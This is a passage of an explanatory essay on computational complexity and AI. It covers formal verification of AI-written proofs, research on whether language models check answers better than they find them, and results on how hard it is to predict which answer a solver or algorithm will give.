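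Formal statements can be much longer than two lines. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. An AI wrote them, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones.

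In October, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. Its statement takes a few lines and was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. They certified the proof the day after its release.

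None of this required anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein used AI models to write a 265-page guide to it, and the draft of 22 November still assumed thirteen steps without proof.

Someone who checks many guesses at a proof has to read the formal statement only once, so the work of reading it affects the bound on predictors less than if it had to be repeated for each guess. But if the formal statement is wrong, the bound applies to a different goal from the one the solver has.

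### Whether language models check better than they find

Con-leche and the program that adds up a list are reliable because people designed them to be. A trained model predicting a solver's answer might have to check its guesses with whatever ability it picked up in training. If it can recognise a correct answer more easily than it can produce one, it can generate several guesses and keep the best.

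*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how, as a model makes more attempts at a problem in mathematics or programming, the chance that at least one is right keeps growing, while taking the most common answer helps less and less by comparison. The right answer is often among the attempts, but a checker is needed to identify it.

Early results were discouraging. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to colour the points in 100 small networks so that no two linked points had the same colour. The problem is NP-complete, and a short loop of code can check an answer. GPT-4 solved 16 networks with one attempt at each. When it also judged its own colourings and tried again after each rejection, for up to 15 rounds, it solved only 2. When a short program judged the colourings instead,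 GPT-4 solved up to 38.

Asking GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times and using the program to pick out a correct answer gave 44. The feedback therefore seems to have mattered less than having enough guesses and a reliable checker.

GPT-4 rejected almost every colouring it checked, including 113 of the 118 correct ones in a set of 500. It gave the right verdict on 72.4% of the set, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring. GPT-4 was better at judging plans for stacking blocks, and checking its own work raised its score on that task from 40% to 55%. A reliable checker raised the score to as much as 87%.

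In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure the difference between finding an answer and checking one. A model answers each question 128 times, scores its own answers and keeps those it scores highly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 30% of all the answers are correct and 40% of the kept ones are, the gap is 10 percentage points. If the model keeps answers at random, the gap is zero on average.

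The size of the gap did not match the complexity of the problems. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four sudoku puzzles with one solution each. Checking a solution means looking at four rows, four columns and four boxes. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and keeping only the answers it approved raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The smaller models gained almost nothing, even though many of them could improve their answers to school mathematics problems by checking them. Song and colleagues suspect that the training data included examples of people checking mathematics but very few of people checking sudoku.

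On trivia questions the gap was under one point for models of every size. This is plausible because someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that the result may depend on which facts the questions covered, and that factual questions can have a gap too.

More recent studies find that models check better than this, but not reliably. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Human experts marked each step, and then each model marked its own. On all but a few problems, the models agreed with the experts on a larger share of steps than they had written correctly. This is encouraging, but the bar is low. A model that writes 70% of its steps correctly would agree with the experts on 70% of steps by marking every one correct, so only agreement above that level shows any ability to find mistakes.

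Models are also especially poor judges of their own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models as checkers. For strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek, checking helped most on answers from a different model family and hardly at all on their own. Strong models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a closely related model had written it.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a checker's ability to recognise correct answers depends mainly on how hard the problem is, while its ability to catch mistakes depends on how capable the model that wrote the answer is. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot, so when a predictor checks its own guesses, the checks may be least useful on the guesses that most need them.

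Language models can be trained to check answers better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compared models trained only to solve problems with models trained to check their own solutions. Training on solving barely improved checking and sometimes made it worse. Even small models became much better at checking when they were trained to do it, including when they judged another model's answers, and they then needed fewer words to solve a problem.

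A better prompt can also improve a model's checking. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had four open models and two leading ones judge proofs from mathematics competitions that people had already graded. Small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. Specialised prompts brought out an ability the small models already had but ordinary prompts had missed, raising their accuracy by up to 9.1% and bringing one of them level with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

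*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models in October on competition proofs with inserted errors. The models' grades matched experts' grades less closely than experts' grades matched one another.

It is also unclear how closely a problem's formal difficulty predicts how hard it is for a model to solve. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) gave twelve models pairs of similar problems, one solvable in polynomial time and the other NP-complete. On average, the models solved 63.8% of the polynomial-time problems and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 94.4% and 68.4%. The models had to find solutions, and they did worse on the NP-complete problems, as complexity theory would suggest.

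*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) tested how often three language models correctly judged whether a logical formula could be made true. The formulas differed widely in difficulty for a SAT solver, by a factor of 51 on one measure, but the models' accuracy showed no matching pattern. On formulas about putting pigeons into holes, changing the presentation without changing the logic cut the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.3, from 100% to under 7%.

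We can learn little from these measurements about predictors that can run programs. A single loop of code could have checked GPT-4's colourings, and a current model could write and run that loop in seconds. If someone can express a goal in code, the model's own judgement matters mainly for choosing which guesses to try. For other goals, such as judging a proof written in ordinary language, the model's judgement may be the only check available. In that case v is small, but the verdict is often wrong.

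### Which tasks training can master

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He calls this verifier's law.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training. People should agree on what a good answer is, checking an answer should take seconds, and many answers should be checkable at once. The verdict should closely match the answer's real quality, and it should be possible to rank answers, not just accept or reject them. Training consists of many small adjustments, and each condition makes them faster or more informative.

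Some answers are very hard to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Other answers become easy to check after some preparation. Reading someone else's code to see whether it works is tedious, but if a person first writes a good set of tests, a computer can check any number of programs quickly. Writing the tests takes effort up front, but v is small from then on.

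Wei's main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has since solved most of them. People tend to choose benchmarks that are easy to check, so we can't learn much from this about how AI does on other tasks. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the law better, because a formal proof meets the first four conditions almost perfectly.

Factoring shows why the words "possible to solve" matter. Checking two proposed factors takes one multiplication, and the result is certain. But a model that guesses 135-digit primes at random will be right less than once in 10^132 tries, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. Wei suggests averaging the results over many examples when a single answer is either right or wrong, but here that average would be zero. The trainers could start with small numbers and work up, though a model might then learn methods that only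 work on small numbers.

Verifier's law is therefore too strong if it means that an answer being easy to check is enough. But if it is roughly right about where AI improves fastest, training will tend to produce the most capable solvers on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are the tasks the bound on predictors applies to.

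## Which acceptable answer the solver gives, and what a wrong spread of probability costs

A solver that has to pick numbers adding up to 9 from the list 3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2 can stop at the first selection that works, but a predictor has to name the selection the solver will give. If the solver answers 3 + 4 + 2, a predictor that named 4 + 5 is wrong, even though 4 + 5 also passes the check.

The two tasks are the same only if the problem has a single acceptable answer. Having only one acceptable answer doesn't make a problem easier to solve.

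### A single answer is no easier to find

An input to an NP-complete problem can have anywhere from zero to exponentially many acceptable answers. Valiant and Vazirani (1986) proved in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* that this variation isn't what makes the problems hard. Anyone with a fast method for solving logical formulas that have exactly one acceptable answer could turn it into a fast randomised method for every problem in NP.

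Adding random conditions can narrow the acceptable answers to one. On the short list, we can toss a coin for each number to decide whether to mark it, then toss one more to decide whether a selection must contain an even or odd count of marked numbers. Suppose we mark 3, 34 and 12, and the last toss gives even. The selection 4 + 5 is still acceptable because it contains no marked numbers, but 3 + 4 + 2 is ruled out because it contains one. Such a condition leaves exactly one of the two selections half the time.

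If there are about a million acceptable answers, a little over 20 such conditions have a fair chance of leaving just one. Nobody knows the number of answers in advance, so we have to guess how many conditions to add. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues, in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, put the overall chance of success at around 1/n for a formula with n variables. That is enough because we can use a checker to reject failures and keep trying.

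It seems very hard to do much better. Dell and colleagues proved that a fast way to leave exactly one answer more than two-thirds of the time would give every problem in NP a small circuit for each input size, which complexity theorists think very unlikely. Valiant and Vazirani's theorem may also need its randomness. In *NP Might Not Be As Easy As Detecting Unique Solutions*, Beigel, Buhrman and Fortnow constructed an imaginary setting where all programs can consult the same source of extra information. Formulas with at most one answer are easy there, but P still differs from NP. A proof of the theorem without randomness would have to be one that doesn't carry over to that setting.

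A predictor that could quickly compute the solver's answer whenever only one exists would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. When there is only one acceptable answer, it is clear which one the solver will give, but the predictor still has to find it.

### Easy to solve, hard to predict

When a problem has several acceptable answers, predicting which one the solver will give can be much harder than finding one. Linear programming is an example. Suppose a carpenter has ten hours, and enough wood for at most four tables and eight stools. A table takes two hours and earns €200, and a stool takes one hour and earns €100. Every hour earns €100, so the carpenter can earn at most €1,000. Four tables and two stools would earn that much, and so would one table and eight stools.

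The simplex method starts with a simple plan, such as making nothing, and improves it one change at a time. George Dantzig's original rule is to make more of the product that adds the most earnings per item. A carpenter who follows this rule makes four tables, as many as the wood allows, and then spends the last two hours on stools. A carpenter who started with stools would make eight of them and then one table.

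Some methods solve any linear program in polynomial time. But Fearnley and Savani (2014), in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, proved that working out which of the optimal solutions the simplex method reaches under Dantzig's rule is PSPACE-complete.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That can be a very long time, because a memory of just 100 bits has 2^100 possible states, and a program may pass through nearly all of them before it stops. PSPACE includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible answer in turn and reuse the same memory each time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, just as NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time method for predicting the result of Dantzig's rule would therefore solve subset sum in polynomial time, along with problems that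 are probably much harder.

In their proof, Fearnley and Savani take any circuit that turns one string of n bits into another and build a linear program on which the simplex method, under Dantzig's rule, applies the circuit 2^n times. The linear program contains two copies of the circuit, which take turns computing a new string and copying the other's result. One bit of the final string determines which of the best solutions the method ends with. Anyone who could quickly predict that solution could therefore learn that bit without applying the circuit 2^n times.

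If a linear program has only one best solution, this difficulty disappears, because any fast method will find that solution. But it can still be hard to predict the steps the simplex method takes to reach it. Fearnley and Savani also proved that it is PSPACE-complete to determine whether Dantzig's rule will ever choose a particular variable.

### Where a step-by-step search stops

Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988), in *How Easy Is Local Search?*, had already found a similar gap in methods that improve an answer through small changes. These methods stop at a local optimum, an answer that no single allowed change would improve. The paper showed that determining which local optimum a particular method reaches can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof uses logical formulas, but it also works with lists of numbers.

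We can write each selection from the short list as six binary digits, with a 1 for each number it includes. The selection 3 + 4 + 2 is 101001, which is binary for 41, and 4 + 5 is 001010, which is binary for 10. Suppose a solver starts at 63, the selection that includes every number, and counts down until it reaches either a selection that adds up to the target or 0, the empty selection. With a target of 9 it stops at 41, so its answer is 3 + 4 + 2. No selection adds up to 30, so with that target it counts down to 0.

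Naming a local optimum for this solver is easy, because nothing comes after 0 and so 0 is always one. But anyone who can predict where the solver will stop can also tell whether any selection reaches the target, which is an NP-complete problem for long lists.

Papadimitriou, Schäffer and Yannakakis (1990), in *On the Complexity of Local Search*, strengthened this result by proving that the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete for some local search methods. Some of these searches are also slow whichever improvements the solver chooses. One example is dividing the people in a network into two teams, moving one person at a time, to maximize the total weight of the links between the teams. According to Ganian, Hoang and colleagues, in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*, for some networks and starting teams, every sequence of improving moves to a local optimum is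 exponentially long.

The same thing happens with games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The Lemke-Howson method finds an equilibrium of a two-player game by following a path. To see why its answer is hard to predict, suppose a network has 2^n points, each with at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out, so that the arrows form separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, the problem is to find any other point where a line starts or ends. An answer is easy to check by looking at the arrows at that point.

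Suppose we ask instead for the other end of the line we were given. It is easy to check that a proposed point is the end of some line, but *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) notes that there is no obvious short certificate that it is the end of the right one. Confirming that may require following the line, which can be up to 2^n points long. Finding this endpoint is PSPACE-complete, and the paper uses that fact to prove that finding any of the equilibria the Lemke-Howson method can reach is also PSPACE-complete, whichever starting choice the method makes.

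A fast checker for acceptable answers may therefore not help confirm that an answer is the one the solver gave. Someone guessing and checking would stop at the first acceptable answer without learning whether the solver had found a different one.

Players' goals may not determine which equilibrium they reach. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. It is an equilibrium for either driver to swerve while the other doesn't. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a procedure that selects a single equilibrium in almost every game. It starts with an easy game based on the players' initial beliefs about one another, gradually changes it into the real game, and follows the equilibrium as it changes. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding the equilibrium this procedure selects is PSPACE-complete too.

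### Running the solver's method

A predictor that knows the solver's method can still run it to find the answer. The hard cases are linear programs on which the simplex method itself would take far too long to be practical.

Such linear programs don't have to be very big. *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules* (2025) proves that Dantzig's rule and many related rules need at least about 2^√N steps on some linear programs, where N is the number of non-zero entries in the constraints. With 10,000 non-zero entries, that is 2^100 steps, ignoring constant factors. But these inputs are unusual, and Fearnley and Savani point out that the simplex method generally works well in practice.

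If P differs from PSPACE, the results rule out a polynomial-time method that always finds the answer Dantzig's rule gives, including when the rule takes exponentially many steps. But a slow solver is not necessarily hard to predict. *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (2014) describes another version of the simplex method, also due to Dantzig, that can take exponentially many steps, yet a polynomial-time method can determine whether a given solution is on its path.

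A goal-only predictor can work out that the carpenter will earn €1,000, but not whether the carpenter will make four tables or one. It can only divide its probability among the plans that earn that much.

### Scoring a forecast

One common way to score such a forecast is with a penalty of log2(1/q) bits, where q is the probability it gave to the answer that the solver announces. The penalty is 1 bit if q is 1/2 and 6 bits if q is 1/64.

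Suppose a solver tosses a coin to choose between 4 + 5 and 3 + 4 + 2. A predictor that has searched the list can give each selection a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. No predictor can do better on average, because the coin toss is unpredictable. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over all 64 selections has a loss of 6 bits. Its excess loss is 5 bits, which is how much higher its average loss is than that of a predictor that knows the solver's true probabilities.

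The uniform predictor pays these 5 bits because it gives too little probability to the acceptable answers as a group. Let S be the set of acceptable answers, and let Q(S) be the total probability the predictor gives them. Here Q(S) is 2/64, or 1/32, and log2(32) = 5. In general, if the solver always gives an answer in S, the predictor's excess loss is at least

log2(1/Q(S)) bits.

To prove this, let P(a) be the true probability that the solver gives answer a, and let Q(a) be the probability the predictor gives it. The excess loss is the average of log2(P(a)/Q(a)) over the solver's answers. For each acceptable answer, let R(a) = Q(a)/Q(S), which is the share of Q(S) that goes to that answer. Then Q(a) = Q(S) × R(a), and the excess loss is

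log2(1/Q(S)) + the average of log2(P(a)/R(a)).

The average in this formula is the excess loss of a predictor that uses the probabilities R(a). It can't be negative, because no forecast has a lower average loss than the true probabilities. (This follows from ln x ≤ x − 1.) So the sum is at least log2(1/Q(S)).

The bound also shows that a good forecast can be used to find answers. If the excess loss is at most e bits, then Q(S) is at least 2^(−e), so an answer drawn at random using the predictor's probabilities is acceptable with at least that probability. If the excess loss is 10 bits, at least one draw in 1,024 will be acceptable on average. By the earlier argument about guessing and checking, a predictor with an excess loss of at most 10 bits on every input must do at least about 0.1% of the work of solving the problem, as long as checking takes little time.

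This assumes that drawing an answer is quick, which it is if the predictor gives probabilities one symbol at a time, as language models do. It also matters whether the 10 bits apply to every list or are an average over many. A predictor with no excess loss on nine lists out of ten and 100 bits on the tenth averages 10 bits, but on the tenth a draw might succeed only once in 2^100 tries. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula from similar reasoning. Roughly, a predictor with an average excess loss of e bits needs at most 2^(e/f) draws per problem to fail on no more than a fraction f of problems. With e = 10 and f = 0.1, that gives the same 2^100.

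### Right answers in the wrong proportions

A low excess loss guarantees that many draws will be acceptable, but a forecast can also produce many acceptable draws when its excess loss is high. Suppose a predictor searches the short list, finds 4 + 5 and stops looking. It gives 4 + 5 a probability of 98% and divides the other 2% equally among the remaining 63 selections. Almost every draw from this forecast passes the check.

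But half the time the solver answers 3 + 4 + 2, and the predictor's loss is then log2(3,150), or about 11.6 bits. Its average loss is about 5.8 bits, only slightly less than the 6 bits it would have lost without searching. If it had given 4 + 5 a probability of 100%, its loss would have become infinite the first time the solver answered 3 + 4 + 2.

Excess loss is therefore a poor guide to how useful a predictor would be as a solver. Chen and colleagues trained language models on a reasoning task about networks and found that excess loss could keep falling while the models became less likely to produce a correct answer in a fixed number of attempts.

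A predictor that finds all the acceptable answers can limit its losses by dividing its probability among them. Suppose it gives 4 + 5 and 3 + 4 + 2 a probability of 1/2 each, but the solver always answers 3 + 4 + 2 because it prefers numbers early in the list. The predictor's excess loss is then 1 bit. If there are M acceptable answers and the predictor gives them equal probabilities, its excess loss is at most log2(M) bits, whatever the solver's habits.

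For example, suppose that a list of 100 numbers has about a million acceptable selections, and the solver always gives the same one. A predictor that spreads probability evenly over all 2^100 selections has a log loss of 100 bits. If it knows the goal and can do the search, it can spread probability evenly over only the acceptable selections, which reduces the loss to about 20 bits. To remove those 20 bits, it would need to know the solver's habits. Without that knowledge, if it had to name a single selection, it would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

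### Where the loss falls

If a predictor gives probabilities one symbol at a time, the probability of the whole answer is the product of each symbol's probability given the symbols before it. The losses on the symbols therefore add up to the loss on the whole answer, but they can be spread very unevenly.

In binary, the two selections that add up to 9 are 001010 and 101001. A predictor that gives each of them probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit on the first digit, which shows whether the solver took the number 3, and no loss on the other five. A predictor that gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every digit has a loss of 1 bit on each of the six.

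Suppose instead that the list has 100 long numbers, only one selection works, and the predictor can manage only a few million steps. It can do little better than guess each of the first 60 digits, so it loses about 1 bit on each. Those digits, once seen, determine what the selection from the last 40 numbers must add up to. Horowitz and Sahni's method can find that selection by computing about two million sums, so the predictor loses nothing on the last 40 digits. Its average loss is only 0.6 bits per digit, but its chance of drawing the whole selection correctly is about 1 in 2^60.

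On a line of Yudkowsky's list that gives a 270-digit product and its two primes, a predictor that can't factor loses bits only on the first prime, since dividing the product by it gives the second. It might not even lose bits on the whole of the first prime, because in 1996 Don Coppersmith showed how to work out the rest of a prime factor quickly from the first half of its digits. A predictor that used this method would lose a little over 200 bits, almost all of them on about 68 digits.

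The loss also depends on the order of the symbols. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) considers the 81 multiplications from 1 × 1 = 01 to 9 × 9 = 81. If someone reads 3 × 4 = 12 from left to right, the loss is about 3.2 bits on each factor and zero on the product.

From right to left, the first digit is the final 2. Twelve of the 81 products end in 2, so this digit adds about 2.8 bits. Four of those twelve products equal 12, so the 1 adds about 1.6 bits. The second factor could then be 2, 3, 4 or 6, so the 4 adds 2 bits. The first factor must then be 3, so it adds nothing. The total is about 6.3 bits, the same as from left to right.

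A real predictor, unlike a perfect one, may do much worse in one direction than the other. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a language model the size of GPT-2 Medium on lines that each gave two primes below 100,000 and then their product, and another on the same lines in reverse. The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible but had an excess loss of about 6.6 bits on the product, because it hadn't fully learned to multiply. The reversed model had an excess loss of about 12.2 bits on the primes. Nearly all of this was on the larger prime, which came first. Given that prime and the product, the model could find the smaller prime by division.

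An excess loss of 12.2 bits means that on average at least one draw in about 4,600 would give the right primes. This isn't impressive, because there are only 9,592 primes below 100,000 and a computer could try dividing by each of them in a fraction of a second. The experiment shows where this model's loss occurred, but the model failed more because of its own limits than because such small numbers are hard to factor.

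### When the solver misses the best answer

So far the solver has always given an acceptable answer. But many solvers want the best answer and don't find it.

Suppose a solver must pick numbers from the short list whose sum is as close as possible to 10 without going over. It repeatedly takes the largest number that still fits. It takes 5, then 4, and stops at 9 because nothing else fits. The best answer is 3 + 5 + 2, which adds up to 10.

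A predictor that searches the whole list will find 3 + 5 + 2. If it gives this selection a probability of 99% and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other 63, its log loss is log2(6,300), or about 12.6 bits, when the solver answers 5 + 4. A uniform guess would have had a loss of only 6 bits. A predictor that follows the solver's habit only has to compare a few numbers, and its loss is zero.

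Solvers often use shortcuts like this on problems whose best answers are too hard to find. Johnson and colleagues describe a common approach to the travelling salesman problem. The solver starts with an arbitrary tour and replaces two of its roads with two others whenever that makes the tour shorter, until no such change helps. It then does the same from as many random starting tours as it has time for, and keeps the shortest tour it found.

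On a large map, the solver will probably not return the shortest possible tour. In that case, a predictor that spent a year finding the shortest tour would be wrong. A predictor that knew the solver's procedure could run it with its own random starts and give the highest probabilities to the tours that came up most often. The goal would still help a predictor that didn't know the procedure, because it rules out the vast majority of tours, which are much too long for the solver to keep.

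Predicting a solver that takes shortcuts can therefore require much less computation than finding the best answer, since the predictor can run the same shortcut in the time the solver took. But the predictor has to know which shortcut the solver uses, and it can't learn that from the goal.

### Equilibria that nobody can compute

Economists often predict behaviour by assuming that people will reach a Nash equilibrium. In rock paper scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three actions at random, with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and actions has an equilibrium, provided the players can choose at random.

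Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, argue that an equilibrium is a credible prediction only if it can be computed efficiently. If the world's fastest computers would need longer than the lifetime of the universe to find an equilibrium, they see no reason to expect real people to reach it. They proved that finding an equilibrium in games with three or more players is as hard as being given one end of a line in a network of 2^n points and finding another end. Chen and Deng soon extended this result to two players. The problem is unlikely to be NP-complete, because a solution always exists. The main evidence that it is hard is that researchers have looked for fast methods for problems of this kind for decades and haven't found any.

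*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the paper, states the objection as a question: "If my computer cannot compute it, how can players in the market do it?" If a market quickly reached equilibrium in every game, someone could find an equilibrium of any game by setting up a market and watching it. Market players also have a harder task than a single computer because they are dispersed and uncoordinated.

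The commentary also gives several replies. Games designed to defeat an algorithm may be rare in real economies. Researchers have found fast methods for many restricted kinds of game and for randomly generated games. Some methods, such as the simplex method, work well in practice even though they are slow in the worst case.

For zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, finding an equilibrium is a linear programming problem, so it takes polynomial time. Daskalakis and colleagues mention games in which each player cares only how many others choose each action, not who they are, as can be true of road traffic. Fast methods exist for finding approximate equilibria in these games. The objection is therefore strongest for large, irregular games that the best known methods can't solve.

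Even if players can find an equilibrium, they may not find the one a forecaster expects. Finding the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff is NP-complete, so players may not settle on it even though it would be a natural prediction. An approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, may be easier to reach, but Daskalakis and colleagues point out that it need not be close to any exact equilibrium. A forecaster could correctly predict that no driver would save more than a minute by changing route and still be wrong about which roads will be busy. To predict that, it may be more useful to know how drivers choose their routes, for instance that most take the same road as yesterday unless it was slow.

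## Whether training can do the search in advance

Suppose an agent works with the same list of 30 long numbers every day, and each morning receives a new target that some of them add up to. A predictor who has the list can do the search before the target arrives, by computing all 2^30 sums (about a billion), sorting them, and storing each with the selection that produces it. When the day's target arrives, the predictor can find it in the table with about 30 comparisons.

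If the list also changes every day, this table is useless. There are about 10^900 possible lists of 30 thirty-digit numbers, so nobody can prepare for each one. Preparation can save work on a new list only if it produces something that helps with lists in general.

Training a neural network is preparation of this kind. It can take months on thousands of processors, and the trained network may then answer in seconds. The bound t ≥ pT − v counts only the predictor's steps after the input arrives, so when we apply it to a trained network, T must be the time the best method takes given the results of the training. For the agent with the fixed list, T is about 30 steps. It is much less clear how small training can make T when the inputs keep changing.

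### Small circuits for hard problems

A trained network that answers in one pass carries out the same operations in the same order for every input of a given length. Complexity theorists describe such a computation as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple operations (gates) that pass their results to one another. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a separate circuit for each length. P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by circuits whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. The definition does not limit the work of finding the circuits, so it allows any amount of training.

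Allowing a separate circuit for each input length makes it possible to solve some problems that no program can. Suppose we number all programs, and the correct answer for every input of length n is "yes" if program n halts and "no" if it doesn't. No program can get this right for every n, because it would have to solve the halting problem. But a circuit for one length needs to store only one answer, so the problem is in P/poly.

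NP-complete problems could therefore have small circuits even if P differs from NP. In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved a theorem that makes this hard to believe.

Suppose a host and a guest each have a list of numbers. The host picks any numbers from the first list, and the guest then has to pick numbers from the second list that bring the total to exactly 1,000. We want to know whether the guest can do this whatever the host picks. If the host's list has 100 numbers, there are 2^100 possible picks, and proving that the guest can always reach 1,000 seems to need a separate reply for each one.

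If subset sum had small circuits, one circuit could supply all the replies. It would only need to answer yes or no, because the guest could use it to decide whether to include each number in turn. We could then ask whether one small circuit gives a reply that brings the total to 1,000 for every pick by the host, instead of asking whether each pick has such a reply.

Longer games lead to longer questions, such as whether every first pick has a reply after which every second pick also has a reply. Theorists sort these questions by their number of turns into the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which has NP on its first level. If NP-complete problems had small circuits, repeating Karp and Lipton's swap would shorten any question with a fixed number of turns to one with two. Most theorists think each extra turn makes the questions harder, so they doubt that the hierarchy collapses this way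 or that the circuits exist.

Nobody has proved that polynomial-size circuits for 3-SAT don't exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis gives little reason to expect such circuits, because circuits implementing the new 3-SAT method would still grow faster than any polynomial.

Like P versus NP, the Karp-Lipton theorem concerns how the computation needed for the hardest inputs grows with input size. A network could still handle every list that a particular predictor will ever receive. But even if such a network exists, training may not find it.

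### A fixed amount of work for each symbol

Language models face a tighter limit. Most of them are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers before they output a symbol. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but the number of operations that can run in sequence doesn't grow with the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use gates that test whether enough of their inputs are 1.

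The limit seems to exclude some problems that ordinary programs solve easily. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives evidence that a transformer can't always determine in one pass whether two points in a network are connected. An ordinary program can start at one point, mark its neighbours, then mark their neighbours, and continue until it reaches the other point or has no new points to mark. A longer path takes more rounds, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

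A transformer can get around this by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each symbol it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so it can build on its earlier results.

Writing a few steps doesn't help a transformer much. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers stay inside TC⁰ if the number of steps they write grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. For example, if a model writes ten steps for a 1,000-symbol input, and each step is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and pick out the one the model would have written.

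Transformers can do much more when they take more steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can, using a number of steps proportional to the input's length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer with two layers can solve every problem in P/poly in polynomially many steps. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program. These results show what a transformer could do with the right parameters, but training may not find those parameters.

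One long chain can also be far better than many short ones. Suppose a path has 20 forks, and the wrong turn at each leads straight to a dead end. A predictor that guesses every turn will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. One that writes down where it has been can back out of each dead end and finish in at most 60 steps.

Written steps don't make a long search shorter, though. A network with a trillion parameters does roughly two trillion operations for each symbol, whether the symbol is easy or hard to predict. Suppose it has to name a selection from a list of 140 long numbers. If it writes only the 140 digits of the answer, it does about 3 × 10^14 operations, while Horowitz and Sahni's method computes more than 10^21 sums. To compute that many sums, it would have to write about a billion symbols first, even if it wasted no operations. Unless the model learned a better method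 during training, it has to do the search after it receives the list.

### Easy to check, hard to continue

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) studies texts that are easy to check once complete but whose next symbol is hard to predict. The proof uses logical formulas, but lists of numbers illustrate the same problem.

Suppose each line of a document gives a list of numbers and a target, followed by a selection that adds up to the target, chosen at random from all those that do and written in binary. If the list is 3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2 with an extra 9 added at the front, and the target is 9, three selections work: the extra 9 alone (1000000), 3 + 4 + 2 (0101001) and 4 + 5 (0001010). The first digit is therefore 0 with probability 2/3. If the target and the extra number are both 30 instead, only 1000000 works, so the probability that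 the first digit is 0 is zero.

In general, the first digit can be 0 only if some selection from the original list reaches the target. A model that always gave the right probability for this digit would therefore solve an NP-complete problem, although checking a completed line takes only a few additions.

Lin and colleagues studied models whose number of parameters and work per symbol grow only polynomially with the length of the text. They showed that if NP-complete problems don't have small circuits, no such model can get the next-symbol probabilities right at every length, however much data and computation its developers use for training. Always estimating the probabilities to within a factor of 1,000 would be just as hard, because the estimates would still distinguish zero from any positive probability. They also showed that for some texts even the nonzero probabilities are hard to estimate.

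The paper describes several ways to escape the limit. A model could store exponentially many answers. It could score completed lines without giving probabilities for each next symbol, which makes checking easy but writing new lines hard. It could also write hidden steps before the answer, as reasoning models now do. Hidden steps after the answer would not help, because the answer would already be written.

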